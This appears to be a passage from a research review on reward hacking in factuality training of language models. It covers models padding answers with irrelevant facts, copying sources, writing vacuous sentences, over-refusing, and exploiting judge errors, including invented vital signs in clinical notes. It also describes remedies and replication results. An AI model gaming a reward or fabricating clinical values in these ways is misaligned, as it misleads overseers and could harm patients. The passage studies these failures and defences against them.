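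### True but beside the point

Rewarding content also gives a model more reason to add claims that are true and verifiable but don't help the reader. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. These facts gave the answer high precision and many supported claims.

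They then measured what each part of the FactGRPO reward contributes. The reward starts from near-precision, S/(T + 1), and can add a detail term with weight λ and a relevance term with weight μ. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
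| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When precision was the only reward, supported claims rose and unsupported claims fell by more than half, yet GPT-4o preferred these answers less often than the untrained model's. Adding a small reward for detail raised precision further but lowered the win rate to 36.9%. When Chen and colleagues read the answers, they found that the model had added general statements that were correct but less pertinent to the question. Such statements are nearly certain to count as supported, so they raise precision and the claim count together, even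 though more claims usually mean more chances to be wrong.

The relevance term helps discourage this padding. It adds 0.1 to the reward when an answer beats the untrained model's answer, with the untrained model itself as the judge. Suppose an answer has 28 supported claims out of 40. Adding ten certain but irrelevant facts would raise S/(T + 1) from 0.68 to 0.75, a gain of about 0.06. If they also turned a sure win into a sure loss, the answer would lose 0.1, so its total reward would fall.

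The protection is only partial, because padding in this example still raises the expected reward if it lowers the chance of winning by less than about 62 percentage points. A detail weight of 0.1 adds another 0.03 for the same ten facts, which nearly cancels the relevance term. This fits the last row of the table, which has the most supported claims and a win rate back below 50%.

The win rate measures overall quality, so it is indirect evidence about relevance, and no human evaluated the answers. It averaged 54.4% but ranged from 65.2% on one test set to 47.1% on another. However, Amatya and colleagues' independent replication also found irrelevant claims, so the problem is not limited to one team's judge. The *G-CARL* reward addresses this problem more directly by counting a claim only if it is both supported and relevant.

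### Copying the source

When the evidence is in the prompt, a model can copy it. Pham and colleagues count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words lie in runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages. They call the other sentences "authored".

Take an answer with n sentences, and let ρ be the share that the model copied. Let s_c be the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, and s_a the same share for self-written sentences. The copied sentences contribute ρn·s_c accepted sentences and the self-written ones contribute (1 − ρ)n·s_a. Dividing the total by n gives the reward:

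R = ρ·s_c + (1 − ρ)·s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If the checker accepts copied sentences more often than self-written ones, the reward R rises with the share of copied sentences, ρ, even if s_a, the acceptance rate for self-written sentences, stays the same. For the untrained Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, the checker accepted copied sentences at a rate of s_c = 0.958 and self-written ones at s_a = 0.847. At those rates, a ten-sentence answer with two copied sentences would score 0.87 on average, and one with all ten copied would score 0.96.

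Qwen3.5-9B learned to exploit this gap during GRPO training. The share of words it copied rose from 38.8% to 72.8%. Unlike ρ, this share counts words rather than sentences. By the end of training, 81.0% of its answers contained no sentence that the model had written itself.

Copied sentences are more accurate than those a model writes itself. In RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the errors, 1.9% of copied sentences contained an error, compared with 12.2% of self-written ones. Copying therefore suits a reader who only wants accurate quotations, but a high reward earned by copying is weak evidence of how well the model writes its own sentences, such as one that combines two passages or answers a question that no passage addresses directly.

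Checkers may also favour copied wording more than accuracy justifies. Wu and colleagues looked at 20 sentences that their factuality model had misjudged and found that they were often worded very differently from the source passages. A model may therefore lose reward for rephrasing its source correctly.

### Sentences too empty to be wrong

The checker can also accept a sentence because it says almost nothing. Pham and colleagues call a sentence vacuous if the checker accepts it with only the question as evidence. For a question about a song, "The song was released" would be vacuous because the question already implies it.

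After the same GRPO training, Llama-3.1-8B learned a template whose most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its answers averaged fewer than eight words and earned a reward of 99.8, with an exact match of 0.5%. A developer who checked only for copying would have seen an improvement, because the share of copied words on ASQA fell from 45.5% to 4.6%.

Extracting only verifiable claims, as VeriScore does, might not stop this, because the claim that a film was made is verifiable. A recall term would help more if it used a list of facts specific to the question, since the template covers almost none of them.

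### Penalties that move the problem

Developers commonly try to stop over-optimisation by penalising distance from the starting model or by penalising the unwanted behaviour itself. Pham and colleagues tried a KL penalty, a copy penalty and DPO training. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. It gives vacuous sentences as a share of the self-written sentences that the checker accepted.

| Training | Reward | Copied words | Words per answer | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
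|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |
| DPO, pairs with equal copying | 90.4 | 44.9% | 60 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

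The KL penalty held copying at its original level, but the model refused more than twice as many questions and wrote shorter answers with more vacuous sentences. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of copied words rose from 45.4% to 50.1% despite the penalty.

The mathematics of the penalty explains why it can't separate good gains from bad ones. The policy that maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence gives each text y a probability proportional to

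π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model. Pham and colleagues used β = 0.04. At this ideal optimum, a text that scores 0.1 higher than another becomes about 12 times more probable relative to it than before, however it earned the extra 0.1. A larger β reduces the shortcuts and the real improvements together. (GRPO rescales its rewards, so actual training follows this formula only loosely.)

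The copy penalty subtracts λ times the share of copied words from the reward. The researchers set λ to the measured gap between s_c and s_a, which was 0.071 for this model, so that copying would earn no more reward than writing. Copying fell sharply, but the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions, typically by saying that the passages did not contain the answer. The checker must have accepted most of these refusals for the reward to reach 92.0. Across all the models and test sets, a judge found that the passages answered at least part of the question in 47.2% of the copy-penalty models' refusals.

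The last row of the table is perhaps the most surprising. The preferred and rejected answers in those DPO pairs contained almost equal amounts of copied text, so the pairs did not directly favor copying, but the model still copied more after training. Training a model to prefer better supported answers seems to be enough to make it copy more from its source.

### Crediting only what the model writes itself

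Pham and colleagues propose a remedy called Authored-Sentence Credit. It gives every sentence its own score, called a credit, which depends on three tests:

- **Copying:** less than half of the sentence lies in copied runs of words.
- **Vacuity:** the checker does not accept the sentence with the question as its only evidence.
- **Support:** the checker gives the sentence a probability p above 0.5 of being supported by the passages.

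A sentence that fails any test earns zero. A sentence that passes all three earns

credit = 1 + log₂ p

which rises from 0 at p = 0.5 to 0.49 at p = 0.7, 0.85 at p = 0.9 and 1 at p = 1. The model therefore gains more from sentences that the checker accepts with confidence.

The method then compares each sentence with every sentence in the eight drafts for the same question. A sentence's advantage is its credit minus the average credit, divided by the standard deviation (plus a tiny constant to prevent division by zero).

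An example adapted from the paper shows how Authored-Sentence Credit differs from ordinary GRPO. Two drafts each contain two well-supported sentences that the model wrote itself. Draft 1 also has a copied sentence, and Draft 2 also has an unsupported one. The checker assigns full confidence to every verdict, and no sentence is vacuous. GRPO compares the rewards of the whole drafts, which are 1 for Draft 1 and 2/3 for Draft 2. Authored-Sentence Credit compares the credits of all six sentences, which are 1 for each of the four well-supported sentences the model wrote and 0 for the copied and unsupported ones.

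| Sentence | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under Authored-Sentence Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Draft 1, each supported self-written sentence | +1.00 | +0.71 |
| Draft 1, copied sentence | +1.00 | −1.41 |
| Draft 2, each supported self-written sentence | −1.00 | +0.71 |
| Draft 2, unsupported sentence | −1.00 | −1.41 |

GRPO reinforces the copied sentence and discourages two good ones because of the drafts they are in. It also rewards writing less. Removing the unsupported sentence from draft 2 would have raised that draft's reward to 1, and GRPO would no longer discourage its other sentences. Under Authored-Sentence Credit, the same deletion would raise the average credit and lower the good sentences' advantage from 0.71 to 0.50.

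The guarantee covers only sentences that fail a test, which always receive the lowest advantage in the group. A correct sentence can still have a negative advantage. For example, if the average credit is 0.67, training discourages a supported sentence with p = 0.7. The method could therefore make a model avoid true statements that are hard to confirm with its checker.

Pham and colleagues trained four models on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth and tested them on other questions from both collections. This version of the method also included the KL penalty. Each table cell gives the value before and after training. Gemma-4-31B judged the errors in self-written sentences, and a small entailment model not used in training produced the other two columns.

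| Model | Test set | Errors in self-written sentences | Supported self-written sentences per answer | Unsupported share of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | ASQA | 5.1% → 4.0% | 1.6 → 2.3 | 13.4% → 10.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | RAGTruth | 2.3% → 1.1% | 3.0 → 3.8 | 10.2% → 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | ASQA | 8.6% → 6.5% | 1.7 → 2.4 | 14.6% → 10.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | RAGTruth | 2.9% → 2.3% | 2.9 → 3.5 | 10.4% → 9.4% |
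| Llama-3.1-8B | ASQA | 11.7% → 6.0% | 0.5 → 0.8 | 11.9% → 11.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RAGTruth | 8.5% → 3.9% | 1.6 → 2.2 | 11.1% → 11.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ASQA | 18.9% → 15.0% | 0.5 → 0.8 | 10.2% → 11.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RAGTruth | 11.7% → 7.1% | 1.2 → 2.0 | 12.2% → 11.4% |

The models' own sentences became more reliable in all eight cases, although only four of the improvements were statistically significant. They also wrote more supported sentences of their own and copied less. On ASQA, exact match stayed within one point of its original value, so the answers did not lose the facts the questions asked for.

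The last column shows less improvement. Copied sentences are rarely wrong, so replacing them with sentences the model writes itself brings back some of the risk of error. For the Llama models, the unsupported share of the whole answer rose slightly in two cases and fell slightly in the other two, and all four changes were small enough to be due to chance.

Human annotators confirmed that self-written sentences improved, though the questions they used came from ELI5, which was not one of the training collections. For each of 250 questions, they compared one self-written sentence from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B with one from the trained model, without knowing which model wrote which. They judged 33.2% of the untrained model's sentences unsupported, compared with 24.8% of the trained model's (p = 0.01).

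The copy test matches exact words, so a close paraphrase counts as the model's own writing. The trained models do not seem to have exploited this loophole much. In 17 of 20 combinations of model and test set, they wrote fewer near-copies than the untrained models.

### One advantage for each sentence

Authored-Sentence Credit changes both what earns reward and which sentences receive it. To see how much the second change matters, Pham and colleagues examined how ordinary GRPO would treat sentences from untrained models. It would neither reinforce nor discourage many of them, because their answer's reward equalled the group average. Among the rest, it would reinforce 75.5% of the supported, non-vacuous sentences that the model wrote itself, 72.0% of the copied sentences and 58.8% of the vacuous ones. An advantage for the whole text discourages unsupported sentences, but it barely distinguishes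 copied sentences from good ones that the model wrote itself.

They also trained Qwen3.5-9B with the new credits summed over each answer, so that every sentence again received its whole answer's advantage. On ASQA, the error rate of self-written sentences was 5.4%, compared with 4.0% for the full method and 5.1% without training. On RAGTruth, it was 2.3%, compared with 1.1% for the full method and 2.3% without training. On these two test sets, the new credits reduced errors in self-written sentences only when each sentence had its own advantage. On three test sets from outside the training collections, both kinds of advantage reduced the error rate. The comparison used only one training run with whole-answer advantages, and two runs of the full method differed by 1.1 points on ASQA.

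Sentence-level rewards are older than this method. For Fine-Grained RLHF, a 2023 method, Wu and colleagues trained three small reward models on errors that people had marked in model answers. One scores each sentence for factual accuracy, another scores each part of a sentence for relevance, and the third scores the whole answer for completeness. Training adds the first two scores at the end of the sentence or part they refer to. The training algorithm is PPO, which is related to GRPO but is older and uses a critic. PPO also passes some credit for later sentences back to earlier ones.

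The method located errors more precisely than a single grade for the whole answer. On 200 questions, annotators preferred its answers to those from ordinary preference training in 30.5% of cases, and preferred the other answers in 24.5%. But the method did not prevent copying by itself. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the average answer grew from 102 words to 179, and they saw the model copying heavily from the passages, even though that training run included a KL penalty.

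Giving the relevance reward more weight also made answers shorter and lowered the factuality score, from 0.860 at the lowest weight to 0.760 at the highest. The researchers suggest that the relevance reward discouraged the model from referring to the passages and pushed it to answer directly, and direct answers contained most of the factual errors.

Pham and colleagues tested a similar sentence-level reward, without the copying and vacuity tests. On ASQA, all four models had a lower error rate in the sentences they wrote themselves than with Authored-Sentence Credit. But each model copied more than before training, and none wrote more supported sentences of its own. Scoring sentences separately therefore makes the reward more precise but doesn't change which sentences are easiest to get accepted.

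### Which shortcuts matter in a clinical note?

If precision were the only reward, writing less would be the most serious shortcut, because a note that leaves out an allergy is dangerous. Claim F1 largely prevents this shortcut by also rewarding recall. However, the recall term can encourage irrelevant claims when the reference list contains everything said during the visit. Recording a patient's remark about the weather then raises both precision and recall. Weighting the list by clinical importance would reduce this incentive.

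F1 still gives a small reward for empty sentences, such as "the patient presents for evaluation". In the earlier example, 27 of the note's 30 claims are supported and the reference has 39 claims, so F1 is 0.783. Adding a supported claim that covers a new reference claim raises F1 by about 0.017. Adding an empty claim that is supported but covers no reference claim raises it by about 0.001, because only precision improves. A model that has no more likely facts to add can therefore still increase its reward with safe, empty sentences.

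Copying is harder to judge because it is sometimes appropriate. A dose should match what the clinician said, and a patient's own description of a pain can be worth quoting. But copying whole stretches of conversation leaves the clinician to read a transcript instead of a note, and it can preserve a statement that the patient later corrected.

If the doctor says "take lisinopril 10 mg once daily in the morning" and the note repeats it exactly, Authored-Sentence Credit would give the sentence zero reward, so training would discourage it. The paper recommends ordinary support rewards for uses where verbatim quotation is preferable. A clinical version might exempt doses, drug names and quoted symptoms, and apply the copy test mainly to the Assessment, where the note should condense and interpret.

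Clinical notes would also need a different vacuity test, because a note does not answer a question. One could check each claim against another patient's transcript, since a claim supported there too probably gives little information about this patient. Nobody appears to have tested either change.

A clinical version would also have to handle missing information. Models trained with Authored-Sentence Credit rarely refuse, even when the passages lack the answer. In 181 comparisons on questions that the untrained model had rightly refused, the trained model's answer had a win rate of 32.3%, counting ties as half a win. The equivalent in a clinical note would be filling in a family history that nobody discussed.

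No published study seems to have measured how much trained note writers copy from the transcript, or how many empty sentences they produce. Jhaveri and colleagues report that GPT-5 more often preferred the trained model's notes for brevity, but they give no note lengths. Olev and Alumäe checked for padding. Their notes were about as long as those of the other leading teams and much shorter than those of the organisers' baseline, which averaged 409 words. The challenge's judge gave their larger system the top conciseness score in its track but rated their smaller system below a competitor, at 4.16 compared with 4.37 out of 5. These figures compare finished systems, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning made the notes longer or shorter. Researchers could measure copying with little more than the five-word match that Pham and colleagues used, applied to the same model's notes before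 and after training.

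## What happens when training exploits a judge's rare mistakes?

Besides shortcuts such as copying and padding, training can exploit a judge's mistakes. Even when the criterion is sound, the judge may apply it correctly to almost every text but overrate a few unusual ones. Those texts are too rare to turn up when the developer tests the judge. But training makes high-scoring texts more common, including the bad ones that the judge overrates.

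### How one note in 1,000 can take over

The exponential formula for a policy trained with a KL penalty shows how rare texts can take over. Let β now stand for the optimisation pressure, which is 1 divided by the weight of the penalty. (The KL formulas above used β for the weight itself.) The best policy is then

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β · R(y)) / Z

where π₀ is the starting model, R(y) is the reward for text y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a short proof. Written in terms of π*, the average reward minus the KL penalty becomes

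(1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π*.

Suppose a judge gives all ordinary notes the same score but gives one kind of bad note 1 point more. The starting model writes the bad kind once in 1,000 notes. With β = 10, the two kinds have these weights before division by Z:

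- **Bad notes:** 0.001 × e¹⁰ = 0.001 × 22,026 = 22.03
- **Ordinary notes:** 0.999 × e⁰ = 0.999

The trained model therefore writes the bad kind 22.03 / (22.03 + 0.999) = 96% of the time. The change is abrupt as the pressure rises:

| β | Share of bad notes |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 10 | 96% |

This judge would look accurate in a test on the starting model's notes, because the extra point causes an average error of only 0.001 points. A sample of 100 notes has about a 90% chance of containing no bad notes. The developer would need about 3,000 notes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

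Real training only approximates this formula, partly because GRPO cannot reinforce a text that the policy never samples. Jhaveri and colleagues sampled about 7,200 notes in their longer run, so a kind of note that occurs once in 1,000 samples would have appeared about seven times even if it had never become more common. Their printed objective also has no KL term, so no penalty would have kept such notes rare once training began to favour them.

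A KL penalty offers less protection if the judge's errors are sometimes enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when extreme errors are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no better than the starting model. The reward models they measured did not seem to have such errors. Claim precision and claim F1 cannot exceed 1, so their errors are limited, but the example shows that training can still exploit a limited error.

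### Quality that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to true quality as training pursues a flawed reward. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then trained text generators against the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's score, which they call the gold reward, first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve followed

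gold reward = d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Quality peaks where log d = a/b − 1. Larger reward models gave higher gold rewards, and so did more training data. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

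*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested language-model judges by training Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria for that question. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and others used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models then marked the same answers against the same criteria, so any gap between the scores comes from the judge rather than the criteria.

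With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria the judge had newly marked as met. On medical questions, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended.

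A test before training understated the difference between the judges. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited criteria about two to four times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, depending on the subject. During training, it wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B.

The judge wrongly gave credit in three ways, about equally often. It accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted answers that covered the right topic but missed the required point. GPT-OSS-120B made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but less often. A claim checker can also make all three mistakes.

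A better judge does not fix poor criteria. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the criteria, but preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them.

### Which mistakes does training find?

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the pattern of a judge's errors matters more than their number. A policy can learn to trigger predictable errors but not random ones. In one of the studies, random errors reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, but Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. In another, the checker wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

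The text that triggers a judge's mistake may be almost empty. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a policy trained with Qwen2.5-72B as its judge ended up writing phrases such as "Solution" with no reasoning after them, and the judge kept rewarding these outputs. Gupta and Joshi report that 94% of the outputs in that work became the words "Thought Process:".

The policy also has to produce the trigger before training can reinforce it. In the arithmetic study, the damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger earned and how often the untrained model already produced it. This is a practical limit on the exponential formula, under which any text with a probability above zero can eventually dominate the policy's output.

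Language-model judges do not always cause this failure. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked an action. They chose this task because software can compute exactly which reasons mattered, so they knew the true reward of every explanation. One flawed checker did not penalise irrelevant reasons, so the model padded its explanations with them. The checker's score reached 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with a language-model judge did no harm, but that judge only had to identify which facts an explanation cited, which is easier than deciding whether a conversation supports a clinical statement.

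Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues also tested each checker on explanations they had built to be faithful, incomplete, padded or wrong. The test revealed the padding problem because it included padded explanations. Developers can test for any other mistake they anticipate in the same way.

### Vital signs that nobody measured

Dandapanthula and colleagues studied the problem in clinical notes. Five of the six authors list an affiliation with Abridge AI, which sells clinical documentation software. Their note-writer was Qwen3-4B, working from doctor-patient conversations in ACI-Bench. The judge was the somewhat larger Qwen3-8B, which gave each of nine parts of a note 0, 1 or 2 points for completeness:

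- chief complaint
- history of the present illness
- review of systems (symptoms the clinician asked about)
- past history and medications
- vital signs
- physical examination
- test results
- assessment
- plan

The reward was the total divided by 18. Physicians could not review thousands of notes, so GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, supplied the "true" score. It rated each note's quality from 0 to 1 and counted invented numerical vital signs. Dandapanthula and colleagues call a note with three or more invented values a severe fabrication.

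In one printed example, the doctor says the patient's vital signs "look completely normal" and gives no numbers. The note, written by a model trained on the original judge, lists a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72, a respiratory rate of 16, a temperature of 98.6°F and an oxygen saturation of 98%. The original judge gave the note 18 out of 18 points. GPT-5.6 Terra gave it a quality score of 0.5 and counted six invented values (blood pressure counts as two) and 12 unsupported claims.

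In this experiment, a judge's mistake is harder to distinguish from a bad criterion than it is in the theory. The rubric lists "vital signs documented" as a criterion and provides the transcript only "for context". It doesn't require the numbers to come from the visit, so the judge arguably followed its instructions. The problem is still relevant here because it affected notes that the untrained model seldom wrote. Only 1.6% of that model's notes contained a severe fabrication.

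The usual precaution is to compare the judge with experts on some of the model's notes and correct the judge's instructions. Dandapanthula and colleagues took eight notes from the untrained model, each from a different visit, and gave the judge's and experts' scores to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which rewrote the rubric to fix the disagreements in those scores. The researchers then trained the note-writer with DPO on 32 pairs of notes ranked by the revised judge.

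After 128 updates, 19.8% of the notes contained a severe fabrication. Average quality had fallen from 0.651 to 0.563, while the original judge's completeness score had risen from 0.830 to 0.875. The odds of a severe fabrication grew about 15-fold, which in the exponential formula means that β times the overrating was about 2.7. The one-in-1,000 example assumes a value of 10, so the pressure here was fairly mild.

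The printed rubrics may explain why this revision failed. The one based on the untrained model's notes warns against inventing values, but it gives partial credit for an honest "blood pressure normal" and generally limits a section with a false claim to 1 point instead of giving it zero. An honest note and one with invented values can therefore both earn 1 point for vital signs. If the visit contains no vital signs, the honest note gets zero, but one with invented values might still get 1.

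### Labelling the notes that training would produce

Dandapanthula and colleagues propose a remedy called envelope sampling, in which experts label notes that an optimised model would write. The developer first trains a temporary copy of the model on the uncorrected judge and draws notes from it. A filter is more likely to accept notes to which the copy assigns a low probability. Experts label the accepted notes, the developer uses the labels to correct the judge, and training starts again from the original model.

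The method is named after the envelope of a set of policies, those that training would produce from each reward that might plausibly be the true one. The envelope's value for each text is the highest probability that any of these policies gives it. Dividing these values by their sum gives the probabilities for choosing which texts to label.

The justification is a limit on how much worse the final policy can be than one trained on the true reward:

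loss ≤ (β/2) · C · V

V is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error over the distribution of texts chosen for labelling. C, the coverage factor, is the largest ratio of a text's probability under any possible policy to its probability of being chosen for labelling. If C is large, training could concentrate on texts the experts would almost never see. Envelope sampling gives the smallest possible C.

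In the one-in-1,000 example, suppose there are only two possible policies, one that writes bad notes 96% of the time and one that almost never does. Labelling the starting model's notes gives a C of about 957, because the first policy writes bad notes 957 times as often as the starting model. Labelling only the first policy's notes gives a C of about 23, because the experts then rarely see ordinary notes. Labelling notes drawn from the envelope gives a C of about 2, because about half of them are bad and half are ordinary.

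In the clinical experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues again used eight labelled notes from the same eight visits. The table shows averages over three runs per method, with 192 test notes at each stage of training.

| Updates | Quality, labels on untrained model's notes | Severe fabrication | Quality, envelope sampling | Severe fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.651 | 1.6% | 0.651 | 1.6% |
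| 32 | 0.663 | 0.5% | 0.659 | 0.5% |
| 64 | 0.589 | 15.1% | 0.666 | 2.1% |
| 128 | 0.563 | 19.8% | 0.658 | 1.0% |

With labels on the untrained model's notes, quality rose slightly and then fell, much like Gao and colleagues' curve, although the early rise could be due to chance. Envelope sampling prevented the fall, and at 128 updates its quality was higher by 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). The rubric produced with envelope sampling gives a note zero points for vital signs if it contains an invented set of numbers.

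The remedy prevented harm more clearly than it improved the notes, whose quality rose from 0.651 to 0.658, a difference that could easily be chance. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. When Dandapanthula and colleagues repeated the training twice with one run's labels and rubrics, severe fabrications appeared in 10 of 128 notes with envelope sampling and 15 of 128 without it. The test used only 16 visits. The two models that rated the notes and rewrote the rubric were both versions of GPT-5.6, so they might miss the same errors.

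The rewriting model was not allowed to add rules based on prior knowledge alone. This keeps the comparison between the two sets of labels fair, but a careful developer might have noticed, without labelling any notes, that "vital signs documented" rewards invention.

An earlier version of the experiment used older models, with one run per method and 1,600 notes from each trained model. Training on the original judge raised the rate of severe fabrications from 0.8% to 22.1%. Using labels on the untrained model's notes reduced the rate only to 17.4%, while envelope sampling reduced it to 0.2%. But correcting the mistake that training had exploited left most of the ordinary errors in place. With envelope sampling, 65.3% of notes still contained some substantive fabrication, compared with 71.9% before training.

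The mathematical guarantee assumes that training reaches the exact exponential form, which a short DPO run does not. It also assumes that the true reward and the corrected judge both stay close to the original judge, which Dandapanthula and colleagues say "typically cannot be verified". If the original judge is badly wrong in an unexpected way, the envelope may miss the texts that matter.

For clinical notes, envelope sampling worked at least as well without its filter. Dandapanthula and colleagues labelled unfiltered notes from the temporary copy, and after 64 updates, 1 of 192 notes contained a severe fabrication and the average note had 3.6 unsupported claims. The figures were 4 notes and 4.6 claims with the filter, and 29 notes and 6.7 claims when they labelled the untrained model's notes instead. The filter did help in simulations where the judge overrated several rare kinds of text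 by different amounts, because the temporary copy mostly produced the most overrated kind and the labels missed the others. For a clinic's developer, the main lesson is probably to read what the optimised model writes before trusting the judge.

### What carries over to claim-level rewards

The Qwen3-8B judge scored parts of a note, not single claims. A claim-level checker tests whether the transcript supports a claim such as "heart rate 72", so it should reject most of the invented values that this judge rewarded. But a claim-level checker also makes mistakes. For example, a lenient one might accept invented normal values because the doctor called the vital signs normal. The exponential formula applies to any reward, including one from a claim-level checker.

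Averaging over claims limits the effect of a single mistake. In a note with 30 claims, wrongly accepting one raises claim precision by 1/30. At β = 10, this makes the note 1.4 times as probable as it would be if the checker had rejected the claim. Wrongly accepting ten raises precision by 1/3 and makes the note 28 times as probable. The greater danger is therefore a way of writing that repeatedly misleads the checker, such as turning every vague reassurance into a specific normal finding.

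A developer could look for such habits by having clinicians check claims from the trained model's notes against the transcripts. Checking 30 claims in each of eight notes would require 240 verdicts, as many as the physician in the Thai experiment gave when reviewing statements for grounding. That review tested GPT-5, which measured the final results, but not Grok-4.3, which supplied the training reward. Jhaveri and colleagues report no clinician check of GPT-4o's verdicts.

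## Do the reported gains survive independent replication?

Nearly all the gains described so far come from the teams that designed the rewards. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent check of five methods for making text more factual. They tried each method in its original setup, then used each one to train the same base model and compared the results on a common set of tests. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results, and no method clearly beat the untrained model on the common tests. The study covered biographies and general questions, not clinical notes, and used smaller training budgets than the original studies.

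### Five methods in their original setups

FLAME, FactAlign and FactGRPO score long answers by their supported claims. The other two methods, KnowRL and FAITH, train on short questions with known answers. KnowRL uses GRPO and gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer, plus terms for format and for the facts in the model's reasoning. Without those terms, an attempt with probability p of being right scores 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two thirds.

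*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the model answer each training question several times. It uses the spread of the answers to estimate whether the model knows the answer and whether its response reflects that knowledge. It then adds the estimate to the prompt and trains the model with PPO on a reward that depends on the estimate. A final stage corrects answers with retrieved text.

The table compares the main published results with those that Amatya and colleagues obtained. An arrow shows the value before and after training.

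| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Gain in biography FActScore over standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME | Helpfulness win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | Change in F1 after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL | Accuracy on attempted questions, released model | 1.92% → 4.56% | 2.00% → 5.71% |
| FactGRPO | Biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
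| FactGRPO | Supported claims per biography | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| FactGRPO | Precision on general factual questions | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| FAITH | Average gain in precision, without the retrieval stage | +1.20 | +0.33 |

The most convincing gain came from a model that FactAlign's developers trained and released. On 190 prompts, it made 12.0 unsupported claims per answer, compared with 14.7 for its starting model, while supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4. F1 rose by 2.7 points, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 4.2.

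Amatya and colleagues retrained a small model, gemma-2b, with FactAlign, and it got worse. They had left out the general-purpose preference data that the original team mixed in, and they attribute the failure to that omission. They cite the original team's own run without the data, in which F1 went from 61.74 to 61.33. But if 61.74 is the full method's score, as it would be in an ordinary ablation, leaving out the data lowered the original team's F1 by only 0.41 points, so the omission can't explain why the retrained model got worse.

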